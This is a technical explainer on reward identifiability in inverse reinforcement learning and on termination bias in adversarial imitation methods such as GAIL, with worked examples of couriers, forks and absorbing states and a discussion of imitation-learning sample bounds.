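Suppose a courier makes one trip a day between two depots, A and B, by either the motorway or the coast road. The job lasts a fixed number of days, and the reward is time-homogeneous, meaning that the reward for each road doesn't change from day to day.

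Suppose we add c to both rewards at A and subtract c/γ from both rewards at B. Over a day at A followed by a day at B, these changes cancel, since c − γ(c/γ) = 0. Because the courier always alternates between the depots, the totals for all schedules of the same length change by the same amount, so the courier's choices stay the same.

If the courier can also spend a day waiting at A, schedules can differ in how many days they include there, so the shift affects behaviour. When the true rewards are all zero, λ is 1, γ is 0.9 and the job lasts two days, a soft-optimal courier waits on the first day 42 per cent of the time. With c = 1, this rises to 83 per cent.

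The learner can work backwards from the last day:

1. Nothing follows the last day, so the odds at each depot give the differences in immediate reward between the options there.
2. On the first day, the odds of waiting rather than driving combine the same reward difference with γ[V(A) − V(B)], where V is the value of starting the last day at each depot.
3. Subtracting the first result from the second gives V(A) − V(B), which shows how the rewards at A compare with those at B.

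With zero rewards, V(A) − V(B) is 0.41, which is just the entropy bonus for having three options instead of two. With the shifted rewards, it is 2.52. In an endless task, the courier would choose the same way every day, so the learner could not make this comparison.

### Cycles and waiting

Kim and colleagues prove a general rule for soft-optimal experts in tasks with deterministic transitions, one starting state and a fixed number of steps. Their rule uses a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. The graph is strongly connected if the expert can get from any pair to any other. It is periodic if some whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. The courier's original graph is periodic because every round trip takes an even number of days.

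If a graph is strongly connected, the rewards of all its state-action pairs can be identified up to a constant from a long enough episode if and only if the graph is aperiodic.

Periodicity matters because it determines which shaping potentials can affect behaviour. In an episode of fixed length, potential shaping leaves a terminal reward that depends on the potential of the last state. In a periodic graph, all trajectories of a given length end in the same group of states, so a potential that differs only between groups doesn't affect any choice. If the expert can end anywhere, any potential that isn't constant affects behaviour.

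Kim and colleagues call a graph coverable if there is some number of steps, T₀, after which the expert could be at any state-action pair. A strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic. For example, an expert with cycles of lengths 2 and 3 can delay by any number of steps from 2 upwards, so it can make a short route take as long as a long one. Kim and colleagues prove that when the graph is coverable, an episode of at least 2T₀ steps allows enough different trajectories to distinguish the rewards. They compare this to how network engineers infer the delay on each link from measurements along whole routes.

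An algorithm that Eric Denardo published in 1977 checks for periodicity in time proportional to the number of arrows in the graph. It finds the greatest common divisor of all the cycle lengths, and the graph is aperiodic if that divisor is 1.

In the original fork, the traveller leaves S and never returns, so the graph is not strongly connected and adding the same amount to both roads would never change a choice. For graphs like this, Kim and colleagues offer a slower test that checks coverability directly. Passing it guarantees that the reward is identifiable in a long enough episode, but the reward may still be identifiable if the task fails.

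One waiting option is enough to make a strongly connected graph aperiodic, because it creates a cycle of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze with cheese, scents and traps should let the mouse stand still. This assumes that the mouse plans for an episode of known length. If it acts as though the episode will never end, its choices don't depend on how much time is left, and letting it stand still does not remove the free numbers.

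### Counting visits

Kim and colleagues left random transitions as an open problem. Theorem 4 of Cao and colleagues covers them, and also allows a known terminal reward g. The proof extends the courier calculation to any number of steps:

1. On the last step, the only future reward is g. The policy therefore gives r(s, a) up to one unknown number per state, v(s), which is the value of being in s with one step left.
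2. The reward is the same on earlier steps, so the learner can use this expression for r in the Bellman equation at every step.
3. For any fixed sequence of actions, this gives V(start) as a known number plus the sum over states of expected discounted visits to s, times v(s).
4. V(start) is the same for every sequence of actions, so comparing sequences gives linear equations in v.

If the task has n states, the learner needs n sequences with linearly independent lists of visits, a condition Cao and colleagues call full action rank. The learner also needs full access, meaning that the expert could be in any state on the last step. These two conditions identify the reward up to a constant if some time-homogeneous reward fits the policy. With full access but not full action rank, the reward is not identifiable.

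Their three-state example is like a fork with a way back. From S the traveller can go to L or R. L leads back to S, and R leads to L. With seven steps and no discounting, three of the possible trips give the following counts:

| Trip | Visits to S | Visits to L | Visits to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, R, L, S, R, L, S | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| S, L, S, R, L, S, L | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| S, L, S, L, S, L, S | 4 | 3 | 0 |

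The three rows are linearly independent, so the task has full action rank. If R led straight back to S instead, every seven-step trip would visit S four times and the goals three times in total. The learner could then compare L with R, but not either of them with S.

For deterministic tasks, Cao and colleagues also give a sufficient episode length. If the start lies on cycles of lengths R₁ and R₂ with no common factor, and the expert can reach every state within d steps, then d + R₁R₂ steps are enough. In this example, that is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 steps. The bound is not tight, since five-step trips already give the independent counts (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2). If the expert can wait at the start, d + 1 steps are enough, which is why the courier needed only two days.

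The same bounds hold with random transitions if, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities is at least the number of possible next states. Suppose one road leads to L nine times in ten and otherwise to R, while another leads to either with equal probability. Taking 1.25 times the first road's probabilities and subtracting 0.25 times the second's gives probability 1 for L and 0 for R. The learner can combine the equations for the two roads in the same way to recover what a deterministic road to L would have shown, even though no traveller can take this combination of roads.

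Checking full action rank directly can be slow because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With four actions and 15 steps, about 268 million sequences could give different visits. Shehab and colleagues replace this check with a linear-algebra test that runs in polynomial time. The test finds every change to the reward that leaves the policy the same, and the reward is identifiable if the only such changes are constants.

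The test was run on a 5-by-5 grid with 15 steps, where each move succeeded 90 per cent of the time and otherwise led to a random neighbouring cell or left the agent where it was. The reward was identifiable from any starting cell. When the agent could no longer stay in the same cell, the reward was not identifiable, probably because an agent that must always move alternates between black and white cells if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, which brings back period 2.

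Shehab and colleagues also show how to use the knowledge that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. This knowledge can make an otherwise unidentifiable reward identifiable. It can also determine the constant if no weighted sum of the features is constant across all state-action pairs.

### Linking states with alternative actions

In an endless task, adding an action can help identify the reward if the reward depends only on the state. The reward for being at S is then the same whichever way the traveller leaves, so a new road adds a choice probability without adding an unknown reward.

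An expert's choice between actions reveals how it compares the states they lead to. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the expert could reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. A task is reward-decomposable if all its states are linked. They show in Corollary 4 that if transitions are deterministic or each state has enough independent actions, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the task is reward-decomposable.

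This corrects the decomposability condition that Fu and colleagues gave for adversarial IRL, which left the role of actions unclear. Cao and colleagues describe a task whose only action can lead to any state. All the states are linked because they can follow the same state, but the demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward because the expert never makes a choice.

This condition is different from aperiodicity. In the three-state example above, L and R are linked because both can follow S. But S can only follow L, and L always leads to S, so S isn't linked to either goal. In an endless task, adding c to the reward at L and subtracting c/γ from the reward at S would therefore leave behaviour the same. In an episode of fixed length, some trips end at L and collect the extra c without the later deduction, so the change affects behaviour.

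Letting the traveller wait at S solves this, because S, L and R can then all follow S. Suppose both goals lead back to S, and the traveller goes left 50 per cent of the time, right 20 per cent and waits 30 per cent. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the odds give

- V(L) − V(S) = ln(0.5/0.3)/0.9 = 0.57
- V(R) − V(S) = ln(0.2/0.3)/0.9 = −0.45

Substituting these values into the formula for the reward shows that the reward for L is 1.77 higher than for S, and the reward for R is 0.75 higher than for S. The traveller waits more often than they go right, although R has a higher reward, because waiting lets them choose again on the next step.

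This calculation works only if waiting at S gives the same reward as setting out from S. If the traveller dislikes waiting, the reward depends on the action, and the learner will get the wrong values.

### An exit with a known payoff

An exit avoids the need for a state-only reward. Suppose that in every state the expert can stop and receive x, after which the episode ends and nothing more happens. Then Q(s, exit) = x, with no future value to work out. For a soft-optimal expert, λ log π(exit | s) = Q(s, exit) − V(s), so

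V(s) = x − λ log π(exit | s)

The expert exits less often from more valuable states. The learner can find the value V of every state from the exit alone, without the transition probabilities or the discount factor. It needs those only to compute the reward of every other action from V using the Bellman equation.

For example, in a task with one state, the expert can either stay or leave. The exit gives a reward of 0, the expert leaves 20 per cent of the time, λ is 1 and γ is 0.9.

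- V = −ln 0.2 = 1.609
- Q(stay) = V + ln 0.8 = 1.386
- r(stay) = Q(stay) − 0.9V = −0.062

Staying has a slightly negative reward, but the expert stays 80 per cent of the time because of the entropy bonus from future choices. Without the exit, staying would be the only action, so any reward would fit the demonstrations.

A perfectly optimal expert who stays would reveal only that V is at least x.

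Exits can also distinguish the two travellers at the original fork. The destination traveller gets 2 at L and 1 at R, while the scenery traveller gets 0.9 for taking the left road and 1 at either goal. A road home from S that pays 0 would not separate them, because both value the left trip at 1.8 and the right trip at 0.9. But suppose they can also leave either goal without collecting its payment:

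| | Destination traveller | Scenery traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left from S | 61% | 65% |
| Goes right from S | 30% | 27% |
| Goes home from S | 9% | 8% |
| Leaves L without collecting | 12% | 27% |
| Leaves R without collecting | 27% | 27% |

The destination traveller is less willing to give up the payment at L. The learner can calculate from the 12 per cent that V(L) is 2.13 and that the payment is 2. It can then infer from the choices at S that the left road itself pays nothing.

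What if the learner doesn't know x, but knows that it is the same in every state? For any action that keeps the episode going, the reward is

r(s, a) = λ log[π(a | s)/π(exit | s)] + γλ Σ P(s′ | s, a) log π(exit | s′) + (1 − γ)x

Only the last term is unknown, and it is the same for all these actions, so their rewards are identifiable up to a constant. That constant can still affect how the result is interpreted. In the one-state example, changing x from 0 to 1 changes the reward for staying from −0.062 to 0.038, so the learner can't determine whether staying is rewarded or penalized. If x varies between states in an unknown way, the rewards again contain free numbers.

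### Anchor actions and wrong anchors

An exit with a known payoff is one example of the econometricians' anchor action, but an anchor doesn't have to end the episode. Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, suggest doing nothing as a natural anchor, since a firm that doesn't enter a market usually earns nothing from it. Their method works in three stages:

1. It estimates the expert's policy from the demonstrations.
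2. It estimates the anchor's Q from the steps where the expert took the anchor, as if no other action existed. The log-odds then give Q for the other actions.
3. It estimates the expected next value by regression and subtracts it from Q, which leaves the reward.

Geng and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reward given the policy and the transition probabilities. Unlike adversarial IRL, the method allows random transitions and rewards that depend on the action. They tested it on synthetic data and used it to study which markets airlines enter.

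The learner can use a known weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of the known reward of a single action, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* both do. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor, while equal weights and an average of zero make the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the one-state example, the zero-sum rule gives 0.057 for leaving and −0.057 for staying, instead of 0 and −0.062. Both sets of rewards produce the same behaviour, so the learner needs outside knowledge to choose between the rules.

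Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Suppose the destination traveller enjoys the walk home from L, so that leaving L without collecting is worth 1 instead of 0. Their choices then match the scenery traveller's column in the table exactly. A learner who assumes that every exit has a reward of 0 will infer a reward of 0.9 for the left road and only 1 for L. If the roads swap destinations, the learner predicts that the traveller will go left 65 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 27 per cent.

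If the learner assigns the wrong value to the anchor, more demonstrations from the same task would not reveal the mistake. Whatever value the learner assigns, any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits some reward. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state, or that it stays the same over time, is more restrictive, and in many tasks the expert's choices could contradict that assumption.

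Even with a wrong anchor, the learner can still predict the effect of a known change in payments that leaves the roads alone.

Rawat and Rust describe a recent application by Lee and colleagues (2026), who studied people reading serialised fiction. Readers could stop at any chapter, and Lee and colleagues set the payoff for stopping to zero, with no further payoffs afterwards. This let them separate how much readers valued the current chapter from how much they wanted to continue the story. They used the estimated rewards to compare pricing policies and found that the publisher could earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free.

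The zero payoff is plausible if readers have similar alternatives whichever chapter they stop at. It would be wrong if, for instance, some chapters tended to come out on the same day as a rival serial. This error would probably affect predictions about moving a charge from one chapter to another less than predictions about reordering the chapters, because moving the charge changes the payments but not where each choice leads.

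Suppose we add a second action with a known payoff, so that one exit pays 0 and another pays 1. Then λ times the log of the probability of the exit paying 1 divided by that of the exit paying 0 should equal 1 in every state. The choices in one state would reveal λ, and the choices in the others would test whether the assumed payoffs are consistent.

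## What goes wrong when the end of an episode counts as zero?

An exit helps a learner find the value of every state, provided the learner knows the value of leaving. Much imitation software sets that value to zero, though nobody chose it deliberately. The program stops adding up rewards when an episode ends, which has the same effect as giving a reward of zero at every later step. Whether zero is good or bad depends on the rewards at the other steps.

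Suppose every step has a reward of −1. A 3-step episode then totals −3 and a 10-step episode totals −10, so the expert prefers the short one. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes the totals to 3 and 10, and the long episode now looks better because it receives the extra 2 ten times instead of three. If the short episode also receives 2 for each of the 7 steps from its end up to step 10, its total is 3 + 7 × 2 = 17, which is 7 more than the long episode's total, the same difference as before.

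With discounting, adding c to each of n steps raises the total by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n. If the absorbing state also receives c, every total rises by the same amount, as in an endless task. Adding a constant is a form of potential shaping, so stopping it when the episode ends breaks the rule that end states need a potential of zero.

### Rewards with a built-in sign

Adversarial imitation learners such as GAIL and adversarial IRL train a classifier to estimate D, the probability that a step came from the expert. They then convert D into a reward for the imitator, and three conversions are common.

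| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D, also used in GAIL | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in adversarial IRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, so each is higher for steps that look more like the expert's. But they differ in whether they encourage longer episodes, and this effect doesn't depend on what the expert wanted. The first reward is positive at every step, so the imitator tends to keep the episode going (survival bias). The second is negative at every step, so the imitator tends to end the episode quickly (termination bias).

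*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two places and a goal. The expert goes from place 1 to place 2 and then to the goal. The imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible classifier gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back. With the always-positive reward and γ = 0.99, the direct trip earns a discounted total of 1.78 and the trip with the loop earns 2.44. The direct trip would earn more only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for the step to the goal.

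The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with a classifier that had learned nothing and output 0.5 at every step, so the robot received a reward of 0.69 for every step it stayed up. Without using any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning.

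Adversarial IRL's reward can be positive or negative, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the imitator's poor steps, so most rewards are negative, and the imitator often learns to end the episode early instead of copying the expert.

### Learning what the end is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues' repair is to learn a reward for the absorbing state too. If the last action happens at step T, the return from that step becomes

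R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) r(absorbing), with the sum running over all t > T.

The sum equals γ r(absorbing)/(1 − γ). Using this closed form directly made training much less stable, so their algorithm puts the absorbing state into the data instead:

1. It adds an indicator to the state, which is 1 after the end and 0 before. All other state variables are 0 after the end.
2. Whenever an episode reaches a terminal state, it appends a step from the absorbing state to itself. It does this for both the expert's and the imitator's records.
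3. The classifier trains on these steps along with the rest, which gives the absorbing state its own reward.
4. The imitator learns its Q values as if the episode continued.

We can check this on the looping imitator. With one absorbing step added to each record, the best classifier gives D = 5/8 for both the step to the goal and the absorbing state. The always-positive reward is then 0.98 for each, and 0.61 for the step from 1 to 2. The direct trip now totals 97.7, and the trip with the loop totals 96.4. Nearly all of each total comes from the time after the episode ends, and the direct trip ends two steps sooner.

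Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no repair, the arm completely failed to imitate the demonstrations, even when it had 600 of them, but with the repair it learned quickly.

The repair lets the demonstrations show whether the expert tried to end the episode or avoid ending it. If the expert finishes promptly and the imitator takes longer, absorbing steps make up more of the expert's record, and the imitator gains by finishing. If the expert stays upright and the imitator keeps falling, the classifier learns to associate absorbing steps with the imitator.

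The learned reward can't show why the expert wanted to stop. A guest who leaves a party early may dislike the party or look forward to going to bed, and these explanations differ only by a constant added to the reward both before and after leaving. The learned reward also doesn't measure how strongly the expert felt, because once the imitator matches the expert, all steps earn the same reward, including the absorbing ones. The classifier can't distinguish endings the expert chose from accidents either. If the expert sometimes falls by mistake, a faithful imitator will learn to fall about as often.

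### When an episode can end in several ways

A single absorbing state also hides differences between endings. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) uses a small grid world with four coloured doors. Opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. With γ = 0.99, reaching the absorbing state is worth 99 times its reward per step, which can easily outweigh the one-step penalty for opening a wrong door, such as a blue one. With the paper's version of the repair, the agent opened the red door only 26 per cent of the time. The paper used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Kostrikov and colleagues, which may account for part of the failure. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending might help, if the learner can tell the endings apart.

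Jena and colleagues instead recommend a neutral reward, meaning one that can take either sign, and use the same formula as adversarial IRL. They compare it with an always-positive reward for an agent that is one step from finishing. Suppose the expert's action earns R and any other action earns 0. The agent can finish and receive R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one, which gives

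γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

When γ is at least 0.618, looping gives at least as much return as finishing, and most applications use a γ close to 1. If a wrong action earns −R instead, the loop's return is −R/(1 + γ), which is always less than R. Ending the episode with a wrong action gives −R, which is also less than R.

This argument assumes a classifier that rewards expert actions and penalises all others by the same amount. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) found that the neutral reward often fails in practice. Wang compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, giving GAIL five demonstrations per task. The table combines some of these results with those of Jena and colleagues. The robot scores are returns, scaled so that 1 is about the expert's level. The grid-world scores are success rates.

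| Reward | Hopper: ends on a fall | Half-Cheetah: fixed length | Empty room: ends at the goal | Four doors: ends at any door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 0.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The choice of formula hardly matters for Half-Cheetah, where every episode has the same length. For Hopper, the neutral reward does as badly as the negative one, probably because an untrained robot takes few steps that resemble the expert's. Most of its rewards are then negative, so it gets the highest total reward by falling over at once.

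Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people thought. But most of these tasks involve staying upright, so a bias towards survival helps. The neutral reward also did much better on a two-legged walking task when Wang changed the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the reward formula isn't the only cause.

A positive reward can also be too high for bad steps. One of Wang's formulas, exp(D), never falls below 1, so the worst step receives more than a third of the reward for the best. It scored 0.56 on Hopper and about 0 on the four-legged Ant, where the standard positive reward scored 1.10.

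### A test for termination bias

Because the bias can raise or lower a score, researchers need a test that isolates it. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides one in the form of two very simple tasks, both of which an unbiased method should pass. In each task, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps, or end the episode early from the second state. Every reward is 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should continue, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as possible.

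Each method trained for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds. Two public implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third did the reverse. A researcher who tested only one of the tasks could therefore conclude that GAIL works perfectly or that it fails, depending on which implementation they used.

Freire and colleagues found a related fault in a method that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored endings. Since every step in these tasks has the same reward, every pair of clips tied, and the learned reward kept its random starting values. Some runs reached the expert's level, while others were no better than random. Even when rewards vary, comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, although that constant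 may determine whether the agent should end the episode.

### Padding paths to the same length

Counting the end as zero is not always a mistake. The trajectory formula of maximum entropy IRL gives a 3-step path a weight of e⁻³ and a 10-step path a weight of e⁻¹⁰ when each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the short path is about 1,100 times as likely. Adding 2 to each step's reward reverses these odds. The mix of long and short paths in the demonstrations is therefore evidence about each step's reward relative to stopping.

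In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) handle demonstrations of different lengths by adding an absorbing state with a reward fixed at zero, reachable from any state through an extra action. They pad every shorter demonstration with visits to this state until it is as long as the longest one. Each padded step multiplies a path's weight by e⁰ = 1, so padding doesn't change the learned reward. If each padded step had a reward of 2, padding a 3-step path to 10 steps would multiply its weight by e¹⁴.

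The padding reduces the time needed to fit the model exactly. That time grows in proportion to the longest path's length, rather than with its square, because the algorithm no longer has to treat each length separately. In tests on grid worlds, Snoswell and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 10 times on a 4-by-4 grid and about 100 times on an 8-by-8 grid.

Zero is safe here if the features can represent a constant reward per step, because the learner can then make the other rewards positive or negative to fit the episode lengths in the demonstrations. In GAIL, by contrast, the reward formula fixes the sign of the rewards before the learner receives any demonstrations.

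### Does the fault persist?

Recent work suggests that termination bias can still affect results, although a common benchmark practice hides it. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in fixing every episode of its simulated robot tasks at 1,000 steps. With the length fixed, adding a constant to the reward is harmless, but the tasks can't be used to detect termination bias. The paper leaves episode lengths variable in a set of small arcade games because fixing them made performance much worse, so scores on those games can still depend on how a method treats the end of an episode. Its comparison still includes all three conversions from D to a reward as baselines.

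The fault also appears in applications. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial IRL to train simulated drivers, whose episodes end when they crash or leave the road. The classifier usually identifies simulated driving correctly, so the average reward is negative, and the drivers often learn to end their episodes as fast as possible. An earlier project had added 5 to every reward to prevent this. Konstantinidis and colleagues note that a fixed offset gives drivers less reason to survive when the classifier is more accurate. They instead adjust the offset after each round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

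They say that adding a constant encourages survival without changing which behaviour is optimal according to the classifier. But the offset works because, when episodes differ in length, a constant can change which behaviour earns the most reward. This is a sensible patch for driving, since the designers already know that drivers don't want to crash, but it would be wrong for a task that the expert tries to finish quickly.

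*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports this problem in a robot that learned from a human pressing an emergency stop. Each stop counted as the end of the episode, so the robot lost all later rewards. Even with no penalty attached, this was enough to make it avoid stops above all else, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The project fixed this by treating the stop as a truncation, in which the recording ends but the learner still counts the estimated value of the next state.

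Similar errors arise without demonstrations. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals by predicting which states they will visit later. After a failure there are no later states, and ignoring this missing time makes risky behaviour look too good. Correcting for the probability of survival improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks. The correction used a single bit of information about whether each episode had ended in failure.

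## Does it help an imitator to know that the expert is optimal?

Behavioural cloning doesn't assume that the expert is optimal, but methods that infer a reward usually do. With unlimited demonstrations, a learner doesn't need this assumption to collect as much reward as the expert, because it can copy the expert's whole policy. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, asked whether the assumption helps when demonstrations are limited.

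In their setting, an episode lasts H steps, there is no discounting, and each step has a reward between 0 and 1. The learner has N demonstrations and never sees the reward. The state and the step together determine the expert's action. The learner's loss is the expert's expected total reward minus its own, and the goal is to keep this loss small whatever the reward is.

### When the learner doesn't know where actions lead

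*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that, when the transitions are unknown, knowing that the expert is optimal doesn't reduce the worst-case loss. With |S| states, that loss scales as |S|H²/N either way.

Cloning achieves this rate. A cloned policy goes wrong only in states that no demonstration reached at that step. If the expert is in a given state at a given step with probability p, all N demonstrations miss that state with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the expert is there and the demonstrations missed it is p(1 − p)^N. This is never more than about 0.44/N, because the demonstrations rarely miss a state the expert is likely to be in, and the expert is rarely in the states they do tend to miss. Summed over states, the chance of being in an unseen state is at most about |S|/N per step. The imitator can go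 wrong at any of H steps, and each mistake can reduce the total reward by up to H.

To show that no method can do better, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues use a task with a dead end. In every other state, the expert's action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a randomly drawn ordinary state. Any other action leads to the dead end, where there is no reward for the rest of the episode. In a state that no demonstration reached, the learner can only guess the expert's action. The expert is optimal because it earns H, the highest possible total, but knowing this doesn't help the learner guess. Asking the expert for advice during N practice episodes doesn't help either, because a learner that departs from the expert's action reaches the dead end and learns nothing more from that episode.

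A learner that knew the transitions could tell which actions lead to the dead end and avoid them, since no demonstration goes there.

### MIMIC-MD

The 2020 paper also introduces MIMIC-MD, an algorithm that uses known transitions in this way:

1. It splits the demonstrations into two halves.
2. It copies the expert's action wherever the first half shows it.
3. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that the imitator visits each state and takes each action about as often as the expert did in the second half. It counts only trajectories that have already passed through a state missing from the first half.

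The learner can calculate exactly how often the expert follows trajectories made up entirely of states seen in the first half of the demonstrations. It has to estimate only the other trajectories, whose total probability by step t is at most about |S|t/N. Estimating from N samples how these trajectories are distributed over the |S| states at step t gives an error of about √(|S|/N) times the square root of that total probability, or |S|√t/N. Adding this up over H steps gives a bound on the loss of about |S|H^(3/2)/N. With four states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 0.4, compared with 4 for cloning, ignoring constants.

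MIMIC-MD at first seemed to require optimising polynomials of degree H. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues rewrote it as a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on H^(3/2) if the expert can be any policy.

### A fork that the traveller rarely reaches

Their main example is a version of the fork with four states.

- **State 1** is where nearly all episodes start. At each step, the traveller stays there with probability 1 − 1/N and otherwise moves to state 2.
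- **State 2** is the fork. The red road leads to state 3 and the blue road to state 4.
- **States 3 and 4** are the goals, where the traveller stays until the episode ends. Each step in state 3 gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward.

N is also the number of demonstrations. A worst-case bound allows this because we fix N before looking for the hardest task. The expert may take the red road at one step and the blue road at the next, so the learner must learn the choice at each step separately.

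The learner knows where both roads lead, but it can't work out how often the expert ends up in state 3:

1. When N is much larger than H, the traveller is at the fork at any given step with probability about 1/N. The demonstrations therefore include one visit per step on average, and they miss a given step completely with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent.
2. Let U_i be 1 if the expert would go red at step i and 0 if it would go blue. The chance that the expert is in state 3 at the last step is about (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_(H−1))/N.
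3. Suppose a fair coin decided each of the expert's choices in advance. Each unseen choice then has variance 1/4, and there are about 0.37H of them, so the uncertainty in this chance has a standard deviation of about 0.3√H/N.
4. The same holds at each earlier step t, with √t in place of √H. A red choice at step i affects the reward at all H − i later steps, so the errors add up. The expert's total reward is uncertain by about 0.18H^(3/2)/N.

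With 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, that is 0.018.

Without the assumption that the expert is optimal, the imitator can't avoid the problem by always going red. The reward could equally be 1 minus the one above, which would make state 3 the only state with zero reward, and always going red would then lose a lot of reward. The demonstrations would be the same in both cases, since nothing requires the expert to pursue the reward. An imitator that visits state 3 more or less often than the expert will lose reward in one of the two cases, so it has to match the expert closely. It can't do this reliably because the demonstrations don't show all of the expert's choices.

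Rajaraman and colleagues prove this for three states by merging state 1 with the two goals. For every learner, there is a task on which, with some fixed positive probability, its loss is at least a constant times H^(3/2)/N. One line of the published proof counts the steps that the demonstrations visited instead of those they missed, but correcting this changes only the constants.

### How optimality undoes the example

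If the reward is in state 3, an optimal expert goes red at every step where the choice matters, so a single observed choice reveals the whole policy. The chance that no demonstration reaches the fork is about e^(−H).

We can make the expert optimal while keeping its choices unpredictable by moving the reward from the goals to the roads. At each step, the road the expert would take gives a reward of 1, and the goals give none. The learner still doesn't see 37 per cent of the choices, but taking a wrong road now loses only a single reward of 1. The uncertainty in the last step's reward is about 1/N instead of √H/N, because only a traveller who is at the fork then can receive any reward. An imitator that guesses at the unseen steps loses about 0.18H/N in total, or 0.0018 with the same numbers as before.

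| Where the reward is | What one red choice by an optimal expert reveals | Loss from a wrong road at step i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step in state 3 | The choice at every other step | H − i |
| 1 for the road that the expert takes | The choice at that step only | 1 |

No reward function with values between 0 and 1 can make the choices unpredictable and also make a wrong choice lose much reward. The advantage of red over blue is the difference between the rewards on the two roads plus the difference between the rewards collected from states 3 and 4 from then on. The first difference is at most 1 in size, and the second changes by at most 1 per step, so over k steps the advantage changes by at most k + 2. If the expert went red at some step, going red k steps earlier or later therefore loses at most k + 2, however long the episode is. About 86 per cent of unseen steps are right next to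 an observed step, so copying the choice at the nearest observed step keeps the average loss in proportion to H/N.

This result depends on the limit on each reward. Potential shaping could move the whole reward of H − i from state 3 onto the road, but the road would then give far more than 1 in a single step. If roads could give that much, an optimal expert's choices could be unpredictable, and an imitator could lose a lot of reward by failing to match them.

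Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound of about H log(NH)/N on this task using a different method, which extends to other tasks. The bound holds with probability 0.99 for any reward that makes the expert optimal. Their imitator divides the episode into blocks of about log(NH) steps, and in each block it goes red as often as the demonstrations did there.

Knowing that the expert is optimal can't reduce the loss much further in general. The 2020 paper gives a task with known transitions in which the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode and only the expert's action earns a reward. If no demonstration began in that state, the learner doesn't know the right action at any step. The loss is therefore of order |S|H/N even though the expert is optimal.

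### Matching the expert on average

Suppose the imitator only needs to match the expert's chance of being in state 3 at the last step. It can pool all the choices demonstrated at the fork. If 30 were red and 20 blue, it goes red with probability 60 per cent at every step. This share may be too high or too low in any one data set, but averaged over data sets it is almost exactly right. The only error in the average comes from data sets in which no demonstration reaches the fork, and it is of order 1/N at most.

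A more obvious estimate divides the number of red choices by the number of fork visits the learner expects from the known transitions, but this can exceed 1, which no probability can. For example, 55 red choices in 50 expected visits give 1.1. Capping such values at 1 biases the average, and for estimates of this kind the bias can be of order √H/N.

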